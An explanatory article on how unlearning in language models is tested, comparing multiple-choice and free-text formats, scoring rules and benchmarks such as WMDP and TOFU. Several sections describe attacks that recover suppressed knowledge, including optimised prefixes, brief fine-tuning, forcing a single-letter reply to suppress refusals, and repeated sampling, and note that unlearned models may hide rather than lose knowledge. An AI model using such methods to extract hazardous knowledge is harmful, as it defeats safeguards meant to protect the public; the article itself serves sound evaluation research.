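# Recognition and generation tests of what language models have unlearned

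## What are recognition tests and generation tests of unlearning?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained language model without retraining it from scratch. Developers use it on private data, copyrighted books and technical details that could help someone build a weapon. They check the result by questioning the model about that material, and what they find depends a good deal on how they ask.

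Suppose a model is meant to forget that the novelist Stephen King was born in 1947. An evaluator asks "When was Stephen King born?" and the model replies that it doesn't know. When the evaluator asks again with four years to choose from, the model picks 1947. The example comes from Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, who observed that a model can fail to answer a direct question but still get it right in multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank form. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, worry about the opposite error. They point out that most evaluations of dangerous knowledge report only multiple-choice accuracy, and think such scores often overstate how much a model has forgotten because nobody has checked what it writes freely.

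A recognition test supplies the correct answer, and the model has to identify it, as in multiple choice or true/false questions. In a generation test, the model has to produce the answer, as a short answer, a completion or an explanation. A format gap is a difference between the same model's results on the two kinds of test for the same facts.

Psychologists who study human memory have long drawn this distinction, and recognition is usually the easier task. In one standard account, recall requires searching memory for a candidate and then deciding whether it is right, while recognition requires only the decision. But people sometimes fail to recognise words they can recall, which this account alone can't explain. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they had completed two perfect trials, then tested whether they recognised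 the second word of each pair. They missed about 10%. Tulving and Thomson reported such failures again in 1973, and Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, found them for general knowledge as well as for words learned in a laboratory. Muter gave 54 students a list of 32 surnames, half of them famous, and asked them to circle the famous ones. The students then had to supply the same famous surnames from a given name and a short description. They had failed to circle 53.4% of the surnames they later supplied. For example, "Cooper" alone may not bring anyone to mind, while "James Fenimore" brings back the surname. Tulving and Muter both emphasised that what people can remember depends on the cues a test gives them.

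Unlike Muter's list, a multiple-choice question for a language model normally contains the full question as well as the options. A model that fails it has therefore had every cue in the short-answer version, plus four candidate answers. On the two-step account, this failure should be strong evidence that the model doesn't know the answer, but whether it is depends on what unlearning has done to the model.

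### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition of unlearning. It splits the original model's training dataset $D$ into a forget set $D_f$, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a retain set $D_r$, which contains the knowledge to keep. The ideal unlearned model behaves like a never-taught model, one trained on $D_r$ alone. This comparison is rarely possible for large language models, because retraining is too expensive and outside auditors often cannot access the training data. Qiu and colleagues therefore use an aim that does not require a second model, namely that the unlearned model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else.

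The change makes testing harder. A model that was never taught the material would provide a baseline for ignorance in any test format. Without one, evaluators need another baseline, such as the 25% accuracy expected from guessing on four-option questions.

The word "unlearning" also covers two different outcomes. Ye and colleagues define it as modifying a model's parameters to "eliminate or suppress" specific knowledge. Removal means that the knowledge is no longer in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while suppression means that it is still there but the model does not show it. A filter that deletes a model's forbidden replies is purely suppression, since it leaves every weight unchanged. When a method does change the weights, a wrong answer or a refusal could result from either removal or suppression.

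How much it matters whether knowledge is removed or only suppressed depends on the threat. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue for unlearning dangerous knowledge because attackers can bypass a model's refusals with specially built prompts (jailbreaks). They reason that a model without the knowledge cannot help a malicious user even after a successful jailbreak. This is a good argument for removal, but it holds for suppression only as long as no attacker finds a prompt that brings the knowledge back.

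### How the methods work

Most of the methods below fine-tune the original model, meaning that they train it further on a modest amount of data. Fan and colleagues write the general objective as a sum to minimise:

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights, $\ell_f$ is a loss that rewards forgetting on the forget set, $\ell_r$ is a loss that penalises damage on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two losses. The methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$.

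**Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO)** lower the probability of the target text. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text more probable, and gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. Its loss has no lower bound, and it often moves the model so far from the original that the model collapses. NPO limits this by using a loss with a lower bound. Let $r$ be the probability that the unlearned model gives a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. The NPO loss simplifies to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^{\beta})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. As $r$ approaches zero, so does the loss, and lowering $r$ further reduces the loss very little.

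**RMU and circuit breaking** act on the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute as it reads. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), introduced by Li and colleagues, draws one random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and trains the model until text on the target topic produces activations near $c\cdot\mathbf{u}$ at a chosen layer, where $c$ is a scaling constant. Later layers then process text on that topic poorly. A retain term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, instead penalises similarity between the new and original activations on the target text. This pushes the activations away from their original direction without specifying a new one.

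**Refusal training** teaches the model to respond to forget-set questions with refusals. In the variant called IDK, for "I don't know", developers fine-tune the model on forget-set questions paired with refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a refusal as the preferred reply and the model's original, informative reply as the dispreferred one. Training raises the probability of the refusal and lowers that of the original reply.

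**ELM**, short for erasing via language modelling, trains a model to imitate a copy of the original model that has been given a prompt. The prompt opens with a phrase such as "As a novice in bioweapons", so the trained model learns to write about the topic as a beginner would.

**Filtering the training data** means that developers remove documents on the topic from the corpus before training, so it is not unlearning in the strict sense. Most users of a model have no say in that step, and Li and colleagues add that an adversary may later put the information back by fine-tuning. A filtered model is useful for evaluation because it is a never-taught model, so far as the filter caught everything.

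Unlearning methods that intervene at such different points are unlikely to have the same effect in every test format. Training on refusals to direct questions gives the model no example of what to do when the answer appears among lettered options. RMU, by contrast, affects how the model processes any text on the topic, including multiple-choice questions.

### Which benchmarks use which format

Qiu and colleagues sort test items into four formats, of which only multiple choice is a recognition test. In the other three, the model continues a passage, fills in a blank in a passage, or gives a short answer to a question.

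Five benchmarks recur in experiments on unlearning. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is by Li and colleagues. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, so the original model has to learn about them through fine-tuning before unlearning. RWKU uses real celebrities, whom the model already knows about from its ordinary training. MUSE and Who's Harry Potter use copyrighted text. The survey by Qiu and colleagues lists the benchmarks' formats as follows.

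| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Test items | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry | 3,668 multiple-choice questions | Recognition |
| TOFU | 200 invented authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs each | Short answers | Generation |
| MUSE | Copyrighted text | Continuations and short answers | Generation |
| RWKU | 200 celebrities | 3,268 fill-in-the-blank items and 2,879 short answers | Generation |
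| Who's Harry Potter | The Harry Potter books | 300 continuations and 30 fill-in-the-blank items | Generation |

Each format has drawbacks. Running text is plentiful and needs little preparation, but the target of the question can be unclear. For example, Qiu and colleagues point out that "Tom likes to eat" may continue with "apples", "hamburgers" or "at midnight". A short-answer question makes the target clear, but someone must then decide whether a freely worded reply contains the answer. Some evaluators use a second model to judge whether the reply implies the reference answer. Multiple choice has one right option, so a program can score it, but the model may pick that option by chance. The survey also notes that a model choosing from a list cannot evade the question by making up something irrelevant. For that reason, researchers have used multiple choice to attack unlearned models.

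Benchmarks seldom combine the two kinds of test. Of the 18 in the survey's list, five include multiple-choice questions, and only one of those, ELUDe, also has short-answer questions. WMDP and TOFU differ in both format and the knowledge they test, so someone who compares their results cannot tell which accounts for a difference.

### Why WMDP uses multiple choice

Li and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions with four options because they wanted an automatic measure of hazardous capabilities that researchers everywhere could run repeatedly while improving their methods. Multiple choice was already a common way to test what language models know. It also addressed a complaint that developers were checking for dangerous capabilities with private, manual and very specific tests, such as whether a model could help build a biological weapon from beginning to end. Outsiders could not repeat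 these tests, and a model that did poorly on them might still help cause harm in ways they did not cover.

Publishing questions about weapons is itself risky, so the WMDP questions cover precursors to the hazardous knowledge, closely related topics and components of it. WMDP is therefore an indirect measure of hazardous knowledge in its content, as well as in its multiple-choice format. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The whole set cost more than $200,000.

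Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to assist malicious use. A high score, they say, doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since it may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into the steps that lead to a weapon. This is a sensible reading for an unaltered model, because picking an answer is ordinarily easier than supplying one. It is less reliable after unlearning, which Li and colleagues count as successful if it lowers accuracy on WMDP and leaves general abilities intact. Once developers select methods by that accuracy, a model may score low because the method reduced its accuracy without removing the knowledge.

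By that measure RMU did well. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But an unlearned model might keep the hazardous knowledge and decline to answer, so Li and colleagues checked for hidden knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance. This is evidence against the simplest kind of hidden knowledge, but the probes also chose among four options, so this was still a recognition test.

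Their check on free text was much smaller. Using one biology question and one cybersecurity question, they ran an automated search for prompts that would jailbreak Yi-34B, a larger model. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. They call the experiment qualitative, and two prompts are too few to support a general claim. They also write that RMU, which changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

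The same paper did use free text throughout to test the abilities that the model was meant to keep. It reports scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns, alongside MMLU scores. Other work on unlearning shows a similar division. Fan and colleagues list which formats researchers had used to show that each of twelve methods makes a model forget. Five methods had only multiple-choice results, four had only open answers, and three had both but on different benchmarks, so the list doesn't show any method tested in both formats on the same forgotten material.

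## How is a multiple-choice answer read off a model?

Evaluators compute multiple-choice accuracy in several ways. For any prompt, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and an evaluator needs a rule for turning those probabilities into an answer. The same model can get the same question right under one rule and wrong under another. Unlearning makes such differences more likely, because some methods train the model to reply with something other than an answer letter.

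Suppose a model has unlearned facts about an invented novelist, Mara Ellison, whose father was a lighthouse keeper. The prompt asks what her father did for a living, lists the options "A. baker", "B. lighthouse keeper", "C. pilot" and "D. tax inspector", and ends with "Answer:". The model gives A a probability of 0.02, B 0.05, C 0.03 and D 0.01. It gives 0.60 to "I", the start of a refusal such as "I don't know", and spreads the remaining 0.29 over the rest of the vocabulary.

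### Four rules for scoring one question

In the formulas below, $p$ is the full prompt, $q$ is the question without its options, $a_i$ is the wording of option $i$, and $P$ is the probability the model assigns.

**Letter scoring** compares the four letters and ignores everything else:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid p)$$

B has the highest probability of the answer letters, at 0.05, so the model's answer is scored as correct. It would still be correct if the refusal had a probability of 0.90, as long as B stayed ahead of the other letters. This rule is common in work on unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses it on WMDP and treats accuracy close to 25% as successful unlearning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) picks answers in the same way.

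The evaluator must also decide whether to count "C" and "c" together, because they are different tokens. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) adds the probabilities of tokens that stand for the same letter and reports many cases in which this changed the top answer. If "c" had a probability of 0.03 and "b" had 0.005 in the example, C would beat B by 0.060 to 0.055.

**The whole-vocabulary rule** gives the mark only if the correct letter, $\ell^*$, is the most probable token in the entire vocabulary $V$:

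$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid p)$$

Under this rule, the model fails because "I" has a probability of 0.60 and B has only 0.05. The rule is closer to what a user would see, since it checks the first token the model would write under greedy decoding. Evaluators without access to the probabilities can still apply it by having the model write its letter. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) takes that approach because many commercial interfaces do not provide token probabilities.

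**Answer-text scoring** takes the list out of the prompt. The evaluator appends each option's wording to the question and compares the average log-probability per token, where $|a_i|$ is the number of tokens in the option:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a_i} \frac{1}{|a_i|} \log P(a_i \mid q)$$

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, use this formula. The model's input never includes the other options, so their order cannot affect the result, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out. This is still a recognition test, because the evaluator supplies the correct wording and a refusal can't be selected as the answer.

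Suppose that after the bare question the model assigns a probability of 0.03 to "pilot" and 0.02 to "baker", each a single token. It assigns 0.004 to "lighthouse" and then 0.90 to "keeper", and 0.003 to "tax" and then 0.20 to "inspector". The average log-probabilities per token are −2.8 for "lighthouse keeper", −3.5 for "pilot", −3.7 for "tax inspector" and −3.9 for "baker". The correct answer, "lighthouse keeper", has the highest average, so the model is marked correct.

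That result depends on the length correction. The whole phrase "lighthouse keeper" has a probability of only 0.0036, so "pilot" would score much higher without the correction. But averaging favours phrases whose later words are easy to predict. For example, "keeper" is likely to follow "lighthouse" even in a model with no information about Mara Ellison.

*Measurement Artifacts* also tries a version that adjusts for how probable each option is without the question. If "lighthouse keeper" had a probability of 0.00002 on its own and "pilot" had 0.001, the question would make the first 180 times more probable and the second only 30 times. The adjusted score measures how much the question raises each option's probability, which is closer to what an evaluator wants to know.

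Removing the options can also make a question unclear, as with one that begins "Which of the following genes". In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) had to reword 394 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions (30.9%) before asking them without options.

**Greedy free text** lets the model write its reply one token at a time, always taking the most probable:

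$$y_t = \arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid p, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is what the model has written so far. The evaluator then compares the reply with the wording of the correct option. In the example, the reply starts with "I". If "don't" follows with probability 0.90 and "know" with 0.95, the model writes "I don't know" and fails.

| Rule | Options in the prompt? | Result in the example | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
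| Letter scoring | Yes | B 0.05, then C 0.03 | Right |
| Whole vocabulary | Yes | "I" 0.60, B 0.05 | Wrong |
| Answer-text scoring | No | "lighthouse keeper" −2.8, then "pilot" −3.5 | Right |
| Greedy free text | Either | "I don't know" | Wrong |

A free-text answer tests generation only if the prompt leaves out the options. If the prompt includes them, the model can copy one, so the test is still one of recognition.

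Comparing a written reply with an option also takes care. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, audited three ways of scoring models that answer questions about images: a strict rule that accepts a reply only if it starts with the correct letter or equals the correct option's text, a lenient rule that accepts the correct letter anywhere in the reply, and letter scoring. With the options in the prompt, the three methods ranked the models almost identically. Without the options, the lenient rule barely distinguished right letters from wrong ones. A model that had not been trained on the questions scored 0.87 when checked against the right letters and 0.84 when checked against wrong ones.

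The lenient rule could mislead even with the options listed. One model unlearned with NPO named several letters in its replies, so it scored 0.90 under the lenient rule but 0.67 under letter scoring. The higher score would suggest that the model had forgotten much less.

### When the rules agree

For an ordinary model, letter scoring and the whole-vocabulary rule can give almost the same score. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that scored models on the same MMLU questions. LLaMA-65B, the largest model tested, got 63.6% by letter scoring and 63.7% when the correct letter had to be the top token. Each prompt included five solved examples, which show the model that a letter should come next, so few other tokens are likely to rank first.

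The third program compared the probabilities of complete answers, each a letter and its wording, with the options still in the prompt. LLaMA-65B's score fell to 48.8%. The ranking of models also changed. LLaMA-30B scored higher than Falcon-40B on letter scoring (58.4% to 55.8%) but lower on complete answers (45.7% to 52.7%). The prompts also differed slightly between programs, but the scoring probably caused most of these large changes.

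One weaker model, GPT-NeoX-20B, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 26.2% on letters, close to chance, but 33.3% on complete answers. It may have contained some of the knowledge without reliably linking answers to letters, or clues in the wording may have raised its score on complete answers. Either way, a letter score near 25% is not enough to show that a model lacks knowledge of the subject, even before unlearning.

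It is harder to read an answer off a model that tends to refuse. Epifantsev and colleagues studied refusals in two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using WMDP questions. When Llama was asked open questions, 99.5% of its refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. This let them use the probability of "I" as a rough measure of how close the model was to refusing.

They then looked at 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple choice. "I" had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding an instruction to reply with a single letter cut this to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling the model only that the question was multiple choice had much less effect.

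Neither model had undergone unlearning, so we don't yet know how far the instruction would overcome refusals trained in by unlearning. But if it worked as well in the Mara Ellison example, the model would pass under the whole-vocabulary rule with its weights unchanged. A whole-vocabulary score therefore means little unless the exact prompt is reported with it.

*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scoring often misrepresents what instruction-tuned models write, and warned against relying on it where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that models' written answers to MMLU questions were more accurate than their first-token answers and less biased towards particular options. These are good reasons to read the text when predicting what a user will see. When checking whether knowledge has been removed, however, it helps that letter scoring ignores refusals. In the example,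 anyone who read only "I don't know" would miss the model's preference for B over the other letters.

That preference alone is weak evidence, however. B leads C by 0.05 to 0.03, and a model with no information about Mara Ellison would still rank one of the letters first. Evaluators need to ask many questions and allow for lucky guesses to measure a model's knowledge.

### Correcting for guessing

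Suppose a model knows a fraction $K$ of the answers and guesses evenly among $k$ options on every other question. Its expected accuracy is $K + (1-K)/k$. Solving for $K$ gives the correction for guessing:

$$K = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Feng and colleagues give letter-scoring results on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark, for Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning with RMU. The original model scored 64.4% and the unlearned one 29.9%. With four options, the correction works out as follows:

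$$\frac{0.644-0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.53 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.299-0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.07$$

On this account, the original model could answer about 53% of the questions without guessing, and the unlearned model about 7%. About an eighth of the knowledge therefore survived, rather than the nearly half suggested by the raw scores. With 1,273 questions, sampling error alone puts the 7% figure anywhere from roughly 3% to 10%, so the unlearned model was probably doing slightly better than chance.

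The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, but real models may do neither. A model that can rule out two of the four options on a set of questions will get about half of the set right, and the correction will count a third of the set as known. Clues in the options may also help a model that never learned the subject, which would inflate the 7%.

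Unlearning can break the assumption in the other direction. If training pushes a model away from the correct answers, its accuracy may fall below 25%, making $K$ negative. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) corrects its scores for chance and sets values below chance to zero. This is convenient for a summary score, but a result far below chance is informative, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if something in it still distinguishes that answer from the others.

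The correction also stops working if the model can avoid guessing. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP-Bio questions. A model that always chose it would score zero whether or not it knew the answers.

### How the scoring rule changes verdicts on unlearning

Feng and colleagues asked whether common attacks on unlearned models recover old knowledge or add new knowledge, and whether the answer depends on the test format. Most of their experiments used Zephyr-7B, with Phi-1.5 and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for comparison. They unlearned with RMU and NPO and tested on WMDP and TOFU. For TOFU, they wrote a multiple-choice version with 2,000 questions, ten for each invented author.

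Feng and colleagues began with attacks that fine-tune the unlearned model. They cite earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised the RMU model's letter-scoring accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost back to the original 64.4%. That so little unrelated training restored the score suggests the model still had the knowledge. Feng and colleagues also found that letter scores tended to return to the original level after fine-tuning. Answer-text scores on the same questions did not follow the same pattern, and those of NPO models in particular failed to recover.

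This complicates the case for suppression. Fine-tuning may have restored the knowledge in a form that only helps the model choose letters, or it may have repaired the model's general ability to answer lettered questions. Answer-text scoring also has a weakness here, because nearly a third of the WMDP biology questions need rewording once the options are removed, and Feng and colleagues do not mention rewording them. Leaving the questions unchanged would lower scores for every model, though, so it does not explain why NPO models in particular failed to recover.

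The format of the fine-tuning data also mattered, since relearning tended to need fewer examples when that format matched the one used for unlearning. Feng and colleagues took one model unlearned with NPO on multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with RMU on ordinary documents, then fine-tuned each on retain-set data in both formats. Comparing the two models with each other shows little, because they differ in method as well as format, but the two kinds of fine-tuning can be compared within each model.

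Fine-tuning can raise a model's scores on questions about facts it was never trained on. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of their TOFU questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although they expected that learning about one invented author would not help with questions about another. The questions must share patterns that the model can use. Some of the apparent recovery in an unlearned model could also come from such patterns.

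**Adding an optimised prefix** does not change the model's weights. An automated search finds a string of text that, placed before each question, makes the unlearned model more likely to answer correctly. Feng and colleagues compared letter scoring with checking what the model wrote in open generation.

| Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Bio | Letter scoring | Checked open generation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4% | 59.7% |
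| After RMU | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| After RMU, with the prefix | 53.9% | 26.3% |

With letter scoring, the prefix recovered about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, compared with about 32% in open generation. Feng and colleagues call the second improvement small and suggest that the prefix may boost only multiple-choice accuracy. That goes a little too far, because the open-generation score more than doubled, from 10.6% to 26.3%.

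The paper does not specify whether the open prompt still listed the options, so the 26.3% is hard to interpret. If they were listed, copying an option at random would score about 25%, and the prefix might only have gotten the model to name an option again. If they were not, a model would rarely write the right answer by luck, and 26.3% would be a substantial recovery.

The original model's score of 59.7% suggests that it was shown the answer options. That score is higher than the 53% of answers it is estimated to have known after correcting for guessing, and many of the questions are hard to answer without their options. If the options were shown, the RMU model's 10.6% was well below chance, so it must often have written something that matched none of them. In that case, the low score reflects damaged output at least as much as missing knowledge.

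Feng and colleagues also doubt that the letter-scoring recovery came from the unlearned model, since the prefix could in principle contain the answers. Choosing one option out of four takes two bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 questions right takes about 1,430 bits. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits.

The result of the search could have room for the answers without containing them. In the attack discussed here, the search used fewer than ten questions, so most of the answers could not have come directly from those questions. They could have come from a model used in the search. The procedure also encourages the unlearned model's activations to stay close to the original model's, so the search could pick up knowledge from the original.

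To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted. They used this copy and seven of the questions to find a prefix, then gave the prefix to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that a prefix can inject knowledge. That may well be true, but a prefix could also help by getting a small model to handle lettered questions better. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a prefix found using the original model, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

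**A memorisation test** gave the clearest disagreement between scoring rules. For each question, Feng and colleagues searched for a short piece of added text that would make the model answer correctly. The search succeeded if it found one of at most five tokens for the letter tasks, or 20 for free text. They used the first 100 questions from each part of WMDP and defined a correct answer in three ways: letter scoring (CHOOSE), the whole-vocabulary rule (OPTION) and greedy free text (GENERATE). The table gives success rates on the biology questions, where a lower rate suggests better unlearning.

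| Task | Original model | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOOSE | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| OPTION | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GENERATE | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

NPO looks better than the original model on CHOOSE and OPTION but worse on GENERATE. Anyone who ran only CHOOSE would conclude that neither method had done much, while anyone who ran only OPTION would think both had worked well.

A high success rate on CHOOSE is little evidence of the model's prior knowledge, because five freely chosen tokens can carry about 75 bits and selecting a letter takes only two. OPTION is harder because the letter must also outrank every other token, including the start of a refusal or of gibberish. The sharp drop on OPTION may therefore show that unlearning made the models less likely to reply with a letter, rather than less able to pick the right one.

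The result that NPO made matters worse is also uncertain. With 100 questions, each rate has a standard error of up to five percentage points, so the difference between 0.31 and 0.43 could partly be chance. On the cybersecurity questions, a separate NPO model that had unlearned that subject scored 0.48 on GENERATE, the same as the original model.

Feng and colleagues also report how much text had to be added to get the free-text answers. They divide the length of the answer by the length of the shortest addition that produced it, so a lower ratio means the answer was harder to extract. On the biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. By this measure, NPO made the free-text answers harder to extract, even though the success rate on the same task was higher after NPO than for the original model.

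## What counts as producing the knowledge in free text?

A free-text score depends on how the evaluator words the request, how they judge the reply, and how many replies they collect. Any of these choices can change whether a model appears to have forgotten a fact.

### Four ways to ask for a fact

Suppose a biography of Mara Ellison, the invented novelist from the last section, contains the sentence "Ellison grew up on a rocky coast, where her father worked as a lighthouse keeper." An evaluator could test whether a model knows her father's job with any of these tasks.

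| Task | Prompt | What the model must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | "What did Mara Ellison's father do for a living?" | The job |
| Completion | "Ellison grew up on a rocky coast, where her father worked as a" | The next words of the passage |
| Fill-in-the-blank | "Ellison's father was a ____ who kept the lamp lit for passing ships." | The missing words |
| Explanation | "How did her father's job influence Mara Ellison's novels?" | The job and its connection to the novels |

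The completion task gives the model the exact opening of a sentence it may have seen many times, so it can succeed by rote. A model may continue the sentence correctly and still be unable to use the fact anywhere else. This hardly matters for copyright, where reproducing the passage is itself the harm. For private facts, failing at completion is weak evidence of forgetting, because unlearning may have lowered the probability of that one sentence and left the model able to answer a question about Ellison's father.

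Fill-in-the-blank prompts can contain too many clues to the answer. Most people could guess the missing words in the table from the mentions of the lamp and the ships, even if they had never heard of Ellison.

An explanation requires reasoning as well as the fact. A model may retain the fact about the lighthouse but fail to connect it with the shipwrecks in Ellison's novels. A small model might have failed this way even before unlearning, so evaluators need to know whether the original model could give the explanation.

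Some explanation questions can also be answered without the knowledge. *Cascade* (Yu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. The question asks how Hsiao Yun-Hwa's identity as a member of the LGBTQ+ community influenced her work, and the reference answer mentions themes of diversity and inclusion in leadership. A model unlearned with NPO replied that she writes about identity, struggle, acceptance and resilience, which anyone could have guessed from the question.

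### How evaluators judge a reply

The cheapest method is to count shared words. ROUGE-L recall takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the reference answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{LCS}(\text{reply}, \text{reference})}{|\text{reference}|}$$

LCS is the number of words in that sequence. An entailment score instead uses a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. Fan and colleagues report the share of replies that the model classifies as implying the reference answer. A third option is to have a general language model judge the reply, given the question and the reference.

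Suppose the reference answer is "Mara Ellison's father was a lighthouse keeper." The table compares three replies. Its last two columns give expected verdicts, since judge models vary.

| Reply | Correct? | ROUGE-L recall | Entailment | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mara Ellison's father was a baker." | No | 0.71 | No | Wrong |
| "He looked after a lighthouse." | Yes | 0.29 | Uncertain | Probably right |
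| "He worked at a lighthouse." | Partly | 0.29 | No | Depends on the instructions |

The wrong answer gets the highest ROUGE score because it repeats five of the reference's seven words. This also happens with real output. When Yu and colleagues asked a model unlearned with RMU about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, it answered "software engineer" where the reference has "civil engineer". The two sentences share eight of nine words, which gives a recall of 0.89.

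Entailment handles the baker correctly but may reject the correct paraphrase. If the judge model is given only the reply and the reference, nothing identifies "he" as Mara Ellison's father. The judge should also reject "He worked at a lighthouse", since a cook or a painter could work there. That is logically right, but it gives a reply containing most of the fact the same zero as gibberish.

A language model judge that is given the question can work out who "he" refers to, but it may still reject the paraphrase if it requires the exact job title. Its verdict on the partly right reply depends on whether the evaluator told it to look for a correct answer or for any sign of the knowledge. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used a judge that scored replies 0 or 1 on TOFU and from 1 to 3 on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. On WMDP, partly right replies can receive the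 middle grade.

The best method also depends on the reference answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid ROUGE on TOFU because its answers are full sentences in which only a few words state the fact. They use it on MUSE-News, where the answers are short keywords. If the whole reference is "669", ROUGE recall is 1 when the reply contains that number and 0 otherwise.

Fan and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and twelve unlearned versions of it answered WMDP questions, and a small entailment model, a larger one and GPT-4o-mini each scored the answers. The original model scored 0.70, 0.72 and 0.62 respectively. For the unlearned models, the two entailment models' scores never differed by more than 0.02, and GPT-4o-mini's scores were within 0.09 of both. All three judges ranked the unlearning methods in the same order, apart from ties.

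This is good evidence that the ranking of methods doesn't depend on one judge. The absolute scores are less certain, given the gap of up to 0.10 on the original model's answers. Similar totals can also hide disagreements about individual replies, and the two entailment models may make the same mistakes.

The questions also may not have tested generation. In the example Fan and colleagues print, the question includes its four options, and the original model's "open" answer begins with "B." If the other prompts were similar, the model could have copied the correct option, and 0.70 would partly measure recognition.

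### Why one greedy reply is a weak test

Suppose an unlearned model usually calls Ellison's father a baker, but has a probability of 0.02 of answering "lighthouse keeper" when its replies are sampled. Greedy decoding produces "baker" every time, however often the evaluator repeats the question. Users of a chatbot normally get sampled replies, and they can ask again. The probability that at least one of $k$ independent samples contains the right answer is

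$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^k$$

For 100 samples, this is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. The chance passes one half at 35 samples.

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) applied this criticism to unlearning in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* and proposed a way to bound the risk of a leak. An evaluator draws $n$ replies to a question, counts how many leak the answer, and uses a standard statistical formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next reply will leak. If none of the $n$ replies leaks, the limit at 95% confidence is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. For 100 replies without a leak, this is about 3%, which would not rule out the 2% leak in the example.

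Scholten and colleagues applied the bound to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword for the question. Under greedy decoding the model appeared to have forgotten the books, but for 38% of the questions the upper bound was above 10%. The model may have leaked less often than that, because the bound is always higher than the observed rate, especially when there are few samples. Still, sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed.

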